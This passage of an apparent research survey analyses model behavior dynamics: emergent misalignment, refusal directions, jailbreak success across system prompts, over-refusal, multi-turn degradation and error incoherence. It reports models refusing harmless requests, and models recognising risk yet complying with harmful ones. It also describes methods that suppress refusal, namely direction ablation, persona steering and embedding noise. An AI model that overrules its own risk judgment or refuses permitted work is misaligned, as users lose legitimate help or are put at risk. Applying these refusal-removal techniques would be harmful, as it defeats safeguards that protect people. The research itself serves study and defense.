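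*An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) found that apparently strong hysteresis in a model's behavior was mostly a product of the training data. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. About 40 safe examples were enough to restore good behavior, and the second round of risky advice no longer had much effect, as if the model had fallen into a deep basin of good behavior. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Once the researchers matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and they could misalign the recovered model again.

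Models also show few signs of jumping suddenly from one character to another. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that misalignment usually increased smoothly as models learned the narrow task better. They varied the training schedule to look for a model that fitted the harmful data equally well but was less broadly misaligned, and found none. The effect also differed widely between questions. A question's activations before fine-tuning predicted 20 to 50% of the variation in how harmful the later answers were, so the question still strongly affects the answer even when the model's character has changed.

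The size of these effects is uncertain. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that misalignment rates shift substantially when different judges score the same answers or the cutoff for misalignment changes. When Nadaf used Qwen2.5-14B to repeat Betley and colleagues' comparison, the models trained on code with a harmless framing gave misaligned answers 4.5 to 8.0% of the time, compared with 1.8 to 5.2% for those trained on plain insecure code.

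## What do jailbreaks reveal about the boundary of refusal?

Most chat models refuse plainly harmful requests almost every time, but the same models can be made to comply by a jailbreak, an input that gets around their training to refuse. Refusal seems to withstand most random disturbances but fail under a few specific ones. This pattern is more consistent with a safe state that is narrow, or one that follows its input, than with a shallow one, although in at least one model the state also looks shallow. In most of this work, "state" means the model's activations just before it starts its answer.

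### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran 13 open chat models on harmful and harmless instructions and compared the activations. The refusal direction is a difference of means:

r = average activation on harmful requests − average activation on harmless requests

They computed this difference at every layer for each token between the request and the answer, and kept the vector that best controlled refusal on a second set of requests. Removing the component of every activation along this vector made the models refuse far fewer harmful requests, while adding the vector made them refuse harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous.

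Removing a direction from every layer and token is a drastic change, so the experiment shows what refusal depends on but not how close a model normally is to complying. The direction also doesn't account for all of refusal. In one test, after Arditi and colleagues removed the direction from the weights of Llama-2 7B, the model complied with 80% of harmful requests without its usual system prompt but only 23% with it.

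To see what distance to a boundary means, suppose activations had only two numbers, averaging (4, 2) for harmful requests and (0, 2) for harmless ones, so that their difference r is (4, 0). If the model refuses whenever the first number is above 2, the boundary is a vertical line, and the average harmful request is 2 units from it. A push of length 2 straight toward the line reaches it. A push at 60° to that direction must be 4 units long, and a push parallel to the line never reaches it.

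Real activations contain thousands of numbers, so almost every direction runs nearly parallel to such a boundary. With 4,096 numbers, a random push typically moves the activation toward or away from the boundary by only 1/64 of the push's length. Harmful requests can therefore differ in topic, style and length without coming any closer to compliance. This makes refusal look firm in ordinary tests, even though a small push in the right direction can move the activation across the boundary.

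Image classifiers show a similar pattern. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) found that the boundary is close in only a handful of directions. The distance to it grew as more directions were considered, and grew fastest over the first few. The distance varied less between directions in a classifier trained to withstand deliberate disturbances.

The difference of means doesn't always point along the shortest route to the boundary. Suppose the two averages differ by (4, 1), and that within each group the first number varies widely (a standard deviation of 4) and the second very little (0.5). The line that best separates the groups is almost horizontal, because the second number distinguishes them more reliably. If the model's boundary follows that line, a typical harmful request is 2.1 units from it along the difference of means but only 0.6 units by the shortest route.

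*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports a mismatch between two directions that distinguish a model's refusals from its wrong answers. The difference between the two groups' mean activations had 96% of its length in the plane where activations for wrong answers varied most, compared with 47% for the direction that best separated individual cases. A model's position along the refusal direction is therefore an unreliable measure of how far it is from complying.

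### Several directions, perhaps one boundary

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) looked for refusal directions by optimizing vectors for two properties instead of comparing averages. Adding more of the vector should make refusal steadily more likely, and removing it should stop the model from refusing harmful requests without changing its answers to harmless ones.

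They found cones of such directions, with up to five dimensions. Each cone contains every combination λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … of a few perpendicular directions with no negative weights. They also found that the difference of means affects more than refusal. Removing it from Qwen2.5-14B lowered the model's score on a truthfulness test from 70.8 to 63.3, while removing one of their own vectors lowered it only to 67.9.

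Two perpendicular directions can still depend on each other, because removing one may change how strongly later layers use the other. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore searched for directions that removing the others doesn't affect. They found several, so refusal seems to have more than one mechanism.

A single boundary can produce a cone of directions, though. Suppose a model refuses whenever x₁ + x₂ is above 3, and a harmful request has x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 2. Setting either number to zero lowers the sum from 4 to 2, so the model complies. Increasing either number moves a harmless request closer to refusal. Both directions therefore control refusal, as does every blend of them, even though the only boundary is the line x₁ + x₂ = 3.

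*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 categories of refusal. Typical pairs had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6 (an angle of 53 to 66°), and a few were nearly perpendicular. But steering along any of them produced the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The choice of direction mostly affected the style of the refusal.

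Refusal may depend on so few directions because the refusals in training data begin so much alike. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) traces the refusal direction in a small OLMo 2 model to the training signal from the first tokens of refusals. If nearly all the refusals open with the same words, training on them changes the activations in nearly the same way each time. More varied openings can spread the change over more directions, so removing a single vector has less effect. The paper doesn't present varied openings as a complete defense.

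A push can also weaken refusal while moving the activations only slightly against the refusal direction. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) examines a "compliant persona" direction that suppresses refusal when researchers steer with it. This direction's cosine similarity with the refusal direction is −0.18 in a Llama model and −0.28 in a Qwen model, so a push of length 10 toward the persona moves the activations only about 2 or 3 units against the refusal direction. The rest of the push's effect probably arises in later layers, which respond to the persona when they compute whether to refuse.

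An input can also move far along the refusal direction for reasons unrelated to harm. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) reports that in Gemma 3, safe and unsafe images both score high on a refusal direction derived from text. Subtracting the typical effect of an image made the two easier to tell apart.

### The same attack under different system prompts

If the boundary is close in a few directions, harmless context might bring a model nearer to it. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, tested this by keeping the text of each attack fixed and changing only the system prompt. They use "operational state" to mean the condition that earlier context puts a model in. They compared the default state with five others, each set by a system prompt describing a personality, such as an agreeable or an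 anxious one. They tested seven open models with three kinds of attack and 50 harmful requests.

No model complied with any request in any state without an attack. The attacks' success rates sometimes differed enormously between states. The table gives these rates for some of the models under two of the attacks, labeled A and B.

| Model | Attack | Default state | Five personality states |
|---|---|---|---|
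| Llama-2-7B | A | 2% | 10 to 58% |
| Llama-2-7B | B | 16% | 16 to 18% |
| Llama-3-8B | A | 88% | 72 to 84% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | A | 90% | 38 to 86% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | B | 54% | 2 to 58% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | A | 92% | 90 to 96% |

The models ran at temperature 0, so random sampling can't explain these differences. The jump from 2% to 58% was similar on a larger set of 520 requests, where the success rate rose from 1.5% to 54%. But on two other sets of requests, attack A never succeeded against Llama-2-7B in any state. The fragility therefore depends on the combination of model, attack, context and request, and all of these models are now old.

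Some of the personality prompts bear on safety, although Park and colleagues describe them as irrelevant to it. The agreeable personality "values trust, morality, altruism" and tries to do the right thing, which may be why it often lowered the success rate. The conscientious personality is cautious and considers the consequences of its actions, yet it produced the jump to 58%.

In the double well, two inputs can combine to cause a similar jump. A tilt of 0.2 from the system prompt or 0.3 from the attack leaves the safe valley in place, because each is below the critical value of 0.385. Their combined tilt of 0.5 removes it. The model would therefore appear stable in a test that applied only one of them.

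But simple addition can't explain all of the results. In Llama-3-8B, all five personalities made attack A less successful and the third attack more successful. A fixed shift from each personality would change the success of both attacks in the same direction. The evidence for this reversal is weak, because the increases were only two or three requests out of 50.

Rewording the personality prompts also changed the results. For Llama-2-13B, Park and colleagues had another model write ten paraphrases of each description. The ranking of the five personalities stayed the same, and personality explained about 74% of the variation among the paraphrases. But for every personality, the average success rate was 6 to 17 percentage points higher with the paraphrases than with the original wording. For the agreeable personality, it rose from 6% to an average of 18%.

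To connect these differences with activations, Park and colleagues trained a linear classifier to predict from the last input token's activations whether an attack on Llama-2-13B would succeed. They call the classifier's direction a refusal-related axis, although they derived it from attack outcomes rather than a difference of means. Each state's average position on this axis correlated with its attack success rate at 0.94.

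A high correlation between a state's average position on the axis and its success rate is almost guaranteed if the classifier works. Suppose successful attacks average +1 on the axis and failed ones −1, whatever the state. A state with a success rate of s then has an average position of 2s − 1, and the correlation is perfect. A harder test used 15 prompts shared online by users that assign the model ordinary roles, such as tutor or engineer. Attacks succeeded 4 to 64% of the time under these roles, compared with 14% by default. The axis from the personality prompts still separated successes from failures well, but the correlation fell to 0.61, so position explained 37% of the variation in success rate between roles.

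Park and colleagues don't claim that movement along the axis causes the attacks to succeed. But harmless context changes the outcome even without sampling noise, so their results favor the explanation that the safe state is narrow or depends on the input. To tell which, one could strengthen the context in small steps and check whether the activations move gradually or jump. Counting successful attacks wouldn't be enough, because at temperature 0 even a gradual change in activations can flip an answer abruptly.

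Noise can also help an attack. Attack A's success rate against Llama-2-7B in the default state rose from 2% at temperature 0 to 20% at temperature 1. This could happen even if the state is deep without an attack. In the double well, a weak tilt leaves the valley in place but lowers the barrier, so noise that was too weak to carry the particle over before can now do so.

### Barriers that differ between requests

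Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, tries to measure such barriers. The paper treats refusal as one basin and compliance as another, with random disturbances to a request sometimes opening a path between them. In most of the experiments, the disturbance was random noise added to the request's token embeddings. Biroli sampled many answers to each disturbed version and had another language model judge whether they were harmful.

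The probability that one answer to a disturbed version is harmful is

p = min(1, exp(−α − η/T))

Here α is a barrier that depends on the request but not on the temperature T. The second barrier, η, varies between disturbed versions of the request, and a higher temperature makes it easier to cross. The minimum keeps the probability from going above 1. With α = 2 and η = 1, p is 5.0% at a temperature of 1 and 1.8% at 0.5, and it can't exceed exp(−2), or 13.5%, at any temperature.

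For each request, Biroli assumes that η follows an exponential distribution with rate β, which means that low values are the most common and the average is 1/β. Averaging p over all disturbed versions gives the request's effective barrier:

E = −ln(average p) = α + ln(1 + 1/(βT))

The table shows the fitted values at a temperature of 1.

| Model | Mean barrier | Standard deviation across requests | Success rate at the mean barrier |
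|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (base) | 0.72 | 0.32 | 49% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 2.75 | 1.89 | 6.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 3.03 | 0.69 | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 3.07 | 0.55 | 4.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 4.40 | 1.76 | 1.2% |

How much a model's barrier to jailbreaks varies between requests matters as much as its average. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, jailbreaks succeed about 7% of the time on requests whose barrier is one standard deviation below the mean and 0.2% of the time on requests one standard deviation above it, a 34-fold difference. In the 3-billion-parameter version, the difference is only threefold. A model can thus have a high average barrier and still be easy to jailbreak on some requests.

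Biroli adjusted the strength of the noise separately for each model until the median success rate fell between 1 and 5%. Those rates correspond to barriers between 4.6 and 3.0, so the calibration largely determined the average barriers of the four instruction-trained models in advance, and comparing those averages can't show which model is safest. The two versions of Qwen2.5-7B are easier to compare because they received the same noise. Between them, the mean barrier rises from 0.72 to 4.40, which makes a harmful answer about 40 times less likely.

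Barrier height varies with noise even within a single model. When the noise roughly tripled, the mean barrier of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct fell from 6.77 to 3.18, and its standard deviation fell from 1.60 to 0.55. The strongest noise also made some answers incoherent, so part of the decline may not reflect a loss of safety.

The results also depend on the judge. In a human check of 500 answers from the 3-billion-parameter model, only 14% of the answers flagged by the main judge were harmful, compared with 79% of those flagged by a stricter judge. With the stricter judge, the mean barrier rises to 6.53 for this model and 6.07 for the 7-billion-parameter version, which reverses their ranking in the table.

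### Shallow in one model, narrow in another

The kind of stability is clearer from the barrier's two parts than from their total. In Gemma, nearly all of the barrier is α. For a typical request, about 92% of disturbances leave the success rate between 2.5 and 6.9%, so the choice of disturbance matters little. Identical runs of the same disturbed request will sometimes end differently, as one would expect from a shallow safe state. Such a state would also be expected to be sensitive to temperature, but raising the temperature would do little to a barrier that is mostly α.

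Llama's barrier comes mostly from η. Half of all disturbances leave a typical request with a success rate below about 0.4%, but 13% of them give a rate above 23%. This spread fits a narrow safe state. Llama was also very sensitive to the amount of noise, and about 30% more noise raised its median success rate from 0 to 18%. The estimates for Gemma and Llama are rougher than those for the Qwen instruct models, because Biroli tested fewer requests and sampled fewer answers.

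An experiment on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct supports the idea that the boundary is close in only a few directions. Biroli shifted the noise by less than 2% of its length in a direction that should lower the barrier, and the success rate rose from 5.6% to 16.4%. Shifting the noise the opposite way reduced the rate to 2.2%. A random shift twice as large left the rate almost unchanged at 5.9%. The stricter judge counted far fewer harmful answers, but the rate moved in the same directions.

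Biroli also pushed the activations directly along the direction that separates harmful answers from safe ones. Across five evenly spaced settings, from a strong push toward safety to a strong push toward harm, the success rate roughly doubled at each step, from 1.9% to 3.3%, 6.1%, 12.7% and 25.1%. A barrier that shrinks in proportion to the push would produce this pattern, but so would a model without basins whose preference for complying grows steadily.

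The formula doesn't require basins either. Suppose the first token of an answer decides whether the model complies. Eight tokens lead to a refusal and one to a harmful answer, and each of the eight has a logit Δ higher than the harmful one. When Δ is well above T, the probability of a harmful answer is about exp(−Δ/T)/8, or exp(−2.08 − Δ/T). This has the same form as Biroli's equation, but here α reflects only the number of ways to refuse.

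Fitted at a temperature of 1, the formula predicted success at four other temperatures with 3.7 to 7.5 times less error than a version in which the whole barrier depends on temperature. It also predicted success over much longer series of attempts more accurately than two earlier formulas did. These results support the formula as a description of how often disturbed requests lead to harmful answers, but showing that refusal is a basin would require disturbing a model partway through an answer and checking whether it returns to refusing.

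### Maps of harmful answers

In *Manifold of Failure*, Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) use "basin" in yet another sense. They sorted prompts into a grid of 625 cells by how indirect the request is and how much authority the speaker claims. They then searched automatically for a harmful answer for every cell. Two language models scored each answer from 0 to 1 in ten categories of harm, and the highest score became the answer's overall score.

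| Model | Cells explored | Cells above 0.5 | Share of explored cells | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 394 | 370 | 93.9% | 1.00 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 227 | 146 | 64.3% | 1.00 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 452 | 0 | 0% | 0.50 |

Munshi and colleagues call a connected region with scores above 0.5 an "attraction basin", but nothing in the experiment moves from one cell to another. Each cell is a type of prompt, and each prompt gets a single answer in a new conversation. The map is like a chart of the double well that shows where the ball was found but not where it rolls next.

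The maps also keep only the highest-scoring answer for each cell. If one type of prompt leads to a harmful answer every time and another only once in 50 tries, a long enough search will probably mark both cells as harmful. The map measures whether the search could find any harmful answer for each type of prompt, so the 93.9% for Llama-3-8B doesn't mean that the model gives harmful answers to 93.9% of such prompts.

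The percentages also depend on the search method. A different method reached 395 cells for GPT-OSS-20B, of which 73 (18.5%) were above the threshold, instead of 64.3%. Repeating the same search can also change the map. In three shorter runs on Mistral Large 3, an average of 146 cells were above the threshold, with a standard deviation of 77.

GPT-5-Mini's ceiling of exactly 0.50 may come from the scoring. Munshi and colleagues give equal weight to the judges' votes (safe or unsafe) and numerical scores. If neither judge ever voted "unsafe", the votes would add nothing and no answer could score above 0.5. The average of 0.47 would then not mean the typical answer was nearly half harmful. The absence of harmful answers is still good evidence that this model is harder to move with such prompts, since several other search methods also failed.

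The fact that jailbreaks can reach harmful answers doesn't by itself show whether Llama-3-8B's safe state is shallow or narrow. Random sampling could eventually produce a harmful answer in almost any cell if the state is shallow, but a narrow state could give the same result if each cell has at least one effective wording. In GPT-OSS-20B, harmful and safe cells lie side by side. This suggests that small changes in framing matter, which favors a narrow or input-dependent state. But the models ran at a temperature of 0.7, so some of this pattern could be due to chance.

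Running each saved prompt many times would help distinguish these explanations. If most repeats also give harmful answers, the wording is responsible. If only a few do, the search mostly found prompts that happened to produce a rare harmful answer from a shallow state.

### Recognizing harm and answering anyway

When a model writes out its reasoning, researchers can see a safe response fail partway through. Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Outthink Their Safety*, examined how several such models handled 2,000 prompts from a jailbreak collection. They divided the reasoning into three stages: identifying a risk, analyzing it and choosing a response. In nearly 80% of the harmful answers, the model had identified the risk but overruled that judgment. In DeepSeek-R1, the share was 93.7%.

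These percentages are shares of the failures, so they don't show how often a model that identifies harm goes on to answer. They therefore don't by themselves establish that the safe state is a shallow attractor, which the model enters and then drifts out of. Suppose a model identifies the risk in 1,000 requests but still answers 94 of them harmfully, and misses the risk in another 6 and answers those harmfully too. It identified the risk in 94% of its failures, but it also avoided a harmful answer in more than 90% of the requests where it identified the risk.

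Representing a request as harmful may also be a different state from being about to refuse it. *Minionese* (2026) describes work by Zhao and colleagues (2025), who found one direction for whether a request is harmful and another for whether to refuse it. Some jailbreaks suppressed refusal while the model still represented the request as harmful. In those cases, the jailbreak kept the model from entering a refusing state rather than moving it out of one.

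The written reasoning fits this explanation in many cases. In 57% of DeepSeek-R1's overruled judgments, the model treated a warning or disclaimer as enough and answered anyway, so it may never have been heading for a refusal. In another 41%, it reinterpreted the request as innocent, for example by supposing the user might be a student. These cases look more like exits from a safe state, though the wording of the jailbreak may have suggested the innocent reading.

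Researchers could test this by cutting the reasoning off just after it mentions the risk, then sampling many continuations from there. If most continuations end in refusal and the rest fail at unpredictable points, a shallow safe state is the better explanation. If nearly all of them fail, and removing the innocent-sounding details from the request restores refusal, the model is following its input.

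## Which failures look like too much stability?

In the dynamical sense, a model is rigid only if it resists leaving a state. Giving the same bad answer every time does not establish this, because training may have taught the model that answer. Four common failures look like rigidity: refusing harmless requests, giving similar answers to open-ended questions, failing to recover from an early mistake, and solving a familiar problem instead of the stated one. Of these, failing to recover fits the definition best, and giving similar answers fits it least.

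If a model is rigid, runs that have entered the state should end similarly, corrections should have little effect, and the model's answer to the same final message should depend on what came before it. Similar results across runs are the weakest evidence, because a system that isn't rigid, such as a calculator, can also give the same answer every time.

### Refusing harmless requests

In over-refusal, a model refuses a harmless request that resembles a harmful one. A standard example, used in *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), is "How to kill a python process", a routine question about stopping a program.

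*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) traces over-refusal to cues in the training data called refusal triggers. A trigger is what remains of a harmful training request after you delete only the harmful words. For example, "Write a detailed guide to making a bomb" leaves "Write a detailed guide to making". The harmless requests that models refused were closer to these triggers in activation space than the harmless requests they answered. If this is right, the model is reacting to a cue in the current request, and we don't need to assume it is stuck in a refusing state to explain the refusal.

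Similar neighboring questions may explain part of the refusal streaks that Simhi and colleagues found, though past refusals could still make new ones more likely. In a smaller test on Llama-3.1-8B, they compared responses to the same question after a refusal and after an answer. The effect of a previous refusal shrank from nearly 60 percentage points to about 17 on one question set and 5 on the other. The comparison is rough because the larger figure averages three models and the smaller test used selected questions, but it suggests that most of the apparent persistence came from similarity between neighboring questions.

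Simhi and colleagues describe persistent models as "geometrically trapped". The average activations for refusing and answering were 34 to 67° apart, compared with 6 to 14° for wrong and right factual answers, and behaviors with wider angles persisted more. But a wide angle isn't enough to make a behavior persist. When the researchers shuffled the topics, the persistence largely disappeared even though the angles stayed about the same.

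*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) tested how earlier turns in a conversation affect whether nine recent models comply with a request. Each of the 60 requests asked for a one-line opinion on which institution of a given kind deserved a particular accusation. A developer might want a model to refuse some of these, so refusals are not necessarily over-refusals. The models received each request alone, after a harmless factual question, or after an extreme version that they were meant to refuse. The extreme version asked for a ranking of every such institution, presented as objectively correct, with insults for anyone who disagreed. The table shows how often six of the models complied with the final request.

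| Model | Asked alone | After a harmless question | After the extreme request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3% | 10.8% | 65.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20.3% | 4.7% | 37.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 0.3% | 13.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.8% | 41.0% | 43.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.0% | 11.5% | 51.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 0.7% | 1.7% |

History clearly affects whether these models comply, but they don't seem stuck in refusal. A model stuck in refusal should comply least often right after refusing, whereas all nine complied least often after the harmless question. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, almost never complied after the extreme request, and it complied even less often after the harmless question.

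The final request may look modest after the extreme one, which would hide some persistence. In all nine models, compliance was lower when the refused request was on an unrelated topic. The effect also depends on which requests are used. When Jordan used requests that the models had refused on public benchmarks, a prior refusal lowered Opus 5's compliance by 13.3 points instead of raising it.

Changing what the user asks for usually ends a refusal. Jordan took 265 refused requests for usable material, such as instructions or code, and rewrote them as requests to explain the same topic. Of the rewritten requests, 263 were no longer refused.

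In *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025), four models refused more often as conversations went on. The test had 30 scenarios of 20 prompts each. The paper attributes the increase to a buildup in the context of departures from the expected answers. But after the first turn, the models saw only the latest prompt and up to four of their own responses. They no longer saw the description of the scenario, which may have contained the information that made the later prompts harmless.

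### Answers that lack variety

Post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, tends to make answers more alike. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) measures this with the branching factor, roughly the number of plausible next tokens:

branching factor = exp(average entropy per token)

The branching factor, the exponential of entropy, measures how many tokens a model is effectively choosing among. If eight tokens are equally likely, the branching factor is 8. If one token has a probability of 97% and another 3%, the branching factor is 1.14. Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 changes those probabilities to 91% and 9%, which raises the branching factor only to 1.35. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) finds that post-training lowers the branching factor, especially early in an answer, and concludes that changing the temperature is unlikely to restore variety without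 badly hurting quality. For questions with one right answer, though, a low branching factor may be desirable.

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025), the largest study of the resulting sameness, gave 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models. Individual models repeated themselves, and different models often gave very similar answers, sometimes with long identical passages.

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) reexamined three of the main claims in the original Artificial Hivemind paper. The original paper's best-known example was that responses to "Write a metaphor involving time" fell into two clusters, but several methods of analysis contradicted this. The original paper had also compared answers to the same prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, which is a weak test because any two metaphors about time have something in common.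 Some excess similarity still remained.

Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changing the prompt reliably made the answers more varied. This is strong evidence against rigidity, because a request for something different is a correction and the models responded to it. If each answer came from a new conversation, the models also had no history to be stuck in. When separate models give the same answer, shared training data or methods are a more natural explanation than each model being in a state it can't leave.

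A narrow distribution of outputs could still be the result of an attractor. Researchers could test for one by forcing the model to start with an unusual opening. If it returned to its usual metaphor a few sentences later, that would be rigidity, but if it continued with the new idea, it would only have had a strong bias toward certain openings.

### Getting lost after a wrong start

The best evidence of rigidity comes from tasks that users explain bit by bit. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) split 600 instructions into small pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per turn. In one math problem, the user first asks how long it will take Jay to get ready for a snowball fight, and only later mentions that Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, that he needs 60, and that 2 melt every 15 minutes.

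Across 15 models and six tasks, including coding, database queries and summaries, average performance was 39% lower when the instruction was given in pieces over multiple turns than when it was given complete. Two turns were enough to cause the loss. Models that received all the pieces in a single list kept about 95% of their original performance, so the wording of the pieces was not the main problem.

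Laban and Hayashi then tried repeating the information. In one version, a final message restated every piece. In another, each message repeated all the pieces so far. The table shows the average scores on four of the tasks.

| Model | Original instruction | All pieces in one list | One piece per turn | One per turn, then restated | Repeated every turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.8 | 84.4 | 50.4 | 66.5 | 61.8 |
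| GPT-4o | 93.0 | 90.9 | 59.1 | 76.6 | 65.3 |

The restated version is a nearly ideal test of how conversation history affects performance. Its final message contains the same list as the single-list version, so the main difference is the conversation before it. That conversation lowered GPT-4o's score by about 14 points and GPT-4o-mini's by about 18. The true effect may be larger, because the restated version also gave the models an extra attempt. Restating the pieces recovered only about half of what the models had lost.

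The models' own early answers are a likely cause. Laban and Hayashi found that models offered full solutions too soon, guessed the missing details and then relied too heavily on those attempts. Long answers added more assumptions. But the extra text might also distract a model without committing it to its earlier answer. Replacing each premature solution with irrelevant text of the same length would show how much the solutions themselves matter.

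An earlier error probably has this effect only if it is relevant to the current task. In Simhi and colleagues' main experiment, a wrong answer to a factual question raised the chance of another wrong answer by 12 to 13 percentage points. In the smaller test, which held the question fixed, the effect was only about 3 points.

The conversations were also highly unstable. Laban and Hayashi ran each instruction ten times and compared a model's 90th-percentile score with its 10th. Giving the instruction one piece per turn lowered the 90th-percentile score by only 16% on average but more than doubled the gap, to about 50 points. With complete instructions, lowering the temperature to 0 shrank GPT-4o's gap from 17.8 to 2.8 points. With one piece per turn, the gap was still around 30 points, even when the simulated user also ran at temperature 0.

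A ball released at the top of the hump in the double well behaves similarly. A tiny push decides which valley it enters, and afterward it's hard to move. So runs can differ greatly from one another even when each run is rigid.

*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) reports such a pattern within single answers. For some harmful prompts, a small DeepSeek reasoning model refused in some runs and complied in others, and its first sentence of reasoning largely determined which it did. The model consistently complied across 15 continuations when researchers made its reasoning begin by trying to figure out how someone might commit identity theft, but consistently refused when the reasoning began by noting that someone was asking how to do this. Sampling continuations from different points in Laban and Hayashi's conversations would show whether an early wrong answer has the same effect.

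### Solving the wrong, familiar problem

In *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) altered well-known problems so that the usual solution no longer worked. In one puzzle about the growth of a rabbit population, the rabbits are permanently infertile, so the population doesn't grow. A reasoning model interpreted "permanently" as "temporarily" and calculated the usual Fibonacci sequence. Another puzzle included a statement that it was not the Tower of Hanoi, which a model treated as a typo.

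The test set has 84 altered math problems and 80 altered puzzles, and each model tried each problem 16 times. Qwen3-32B solved the puzzles in 68% of attempts without extended reasoning and 37% with it. Both modes use the same weights, so the model was able to solve many of these puzzles, but it did worse when it reasoned for longer. Gemini 2.5 Flash did not show this drop and solved the puzzles in 66% of attempts either way.

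Misreading the problem doesn't explain why accuracy is lower with extended reasoning. Jang and colleagues used another language model to check whether the early reasoning reflected the altered conditions. Among the attempts that passed this check, Qwen3-32B's accuracy was 74% without extended reasoning and 38% with it.

They also compared each paragraph of reasoning with the solutions to the original and altered problems. The contamination ratio is the share of paragraphs closer to the original solution. Accuracy changed little while this ratio was below about 40% and fell sharply above it. In wrong answers, contamination grew as the reasoning went on. The 40% level could be a point beyond which a model no longer recovers. But a run that ends with the original answer will contain many paragraphs about the original solution, so a high ratio may be only a result of the failure, not a cause.

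Qwen3-32B answered correctly in 30% of attempts at altered problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, compared with 73% for the originals. Telling the model that the problem contained no errors and that it should follow the instructions raised its score on the altered problems to between 36% and 43%, depending on the wording. Stopping its reasoning after 2,000 tokens raised that score to 51% but lowered its score on the original problems from 73% to 29%.

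Training surely explains why the model is so strongly drawn to the familiar solution. But stopping early helps, which suggests that the reasoning adds to the problem, with each paragraph on the familiar solution making the next more likely. The rigidity would then be in the text generated so far. A direct test would be to insert one paragraph of the familiar solution into a correct run and see whether the model returns to the stated problem.

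### Bias, variance and the "hot mess"

Errors can be split into a consistent part, called bias, and a part that changes between runs, called variance. With squared errors,

error = bias² + variance

Suppose a model receives a harmless request in ten slightly different wordings and refuses nine of them. If an answer counts as 1 and a refusal as 0, the target is 1 and the model's average is 0.1, so the bias is 0.9 and the squared bias is 0.81. The variance, which is the average squared distance of the scores from the model's average, is 0.09. The total error is the sum of the squared bias and the variance, 0.90, of which 10% is variance.

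Now suppose the same model receives a harmful request in ten wordings and complies with three. The target is 0 and the average is 0.3, so the squared bias is 0.09, the variance is 0.21 and the error is 0.30. Variance is 70% of that error. Over both requests, variance is 0.30 of a total error of 1.20, or 25%. The combined figure makes the failures look mostly consistent, even though those on the harmful request are erratic.

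For a single yes-or-no question, the variance share always equals the success rate, so it adds no information. Over many questions, it can distinguish between models with the same failure rate. A model that always fails the same half of the questions has a share of 0, while one that fails every question half the time has a share of 50%.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, call this share error-incoherence. They asked whether capable models will fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by being a "hot mess" with no consistent goal. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and safety questions, usually with at least 30 runs per question. They used a probability-based version of the split for multiple-choice questions, and the unit tests that each attempt passed or failed for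 software repairs.

Errors were more incoherent on questions where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Those questions also tend to be harder, so Hägele and colleagues split each question's runs at the median length. The longer runs were more incoherent but about as accurate. But a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. Length alone therefore probably doesn't make the answers vary, and runs may instead grow long because the model's answer is already unstable.

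Model size had mixed effects. Larger Qwen3 models made errors that were less incoherent on easy questions, but on the hardest questions incoherence stayed level or rose with size, and that trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, small models learned to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step toward a function's minimum. Increasing their size reduced bias faster than variance.

The blog post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, by RobertM, argues that most of the experiments show incoherence staying level or falling as models get larger. It also objects to the word "incoherence", because a model with very little variance and even less bias would count as highly incoherent even though it was almost never wrong. In the discussion of the post, the paper's researchers agreed that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise, and they revised their own blog post.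 They defended the finding about length as extremely robust and said that greater intelligence does not consistently make errors less incoherent.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* questions the comparison of long and short runs. A long argument may be able to justify more of the answer choices than a short one, whichever model writes it. The correlation with length would still hold, but it might come from the questions rather than the models. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* adds that the measure combines at least three mechanisms with different causes and remedies.

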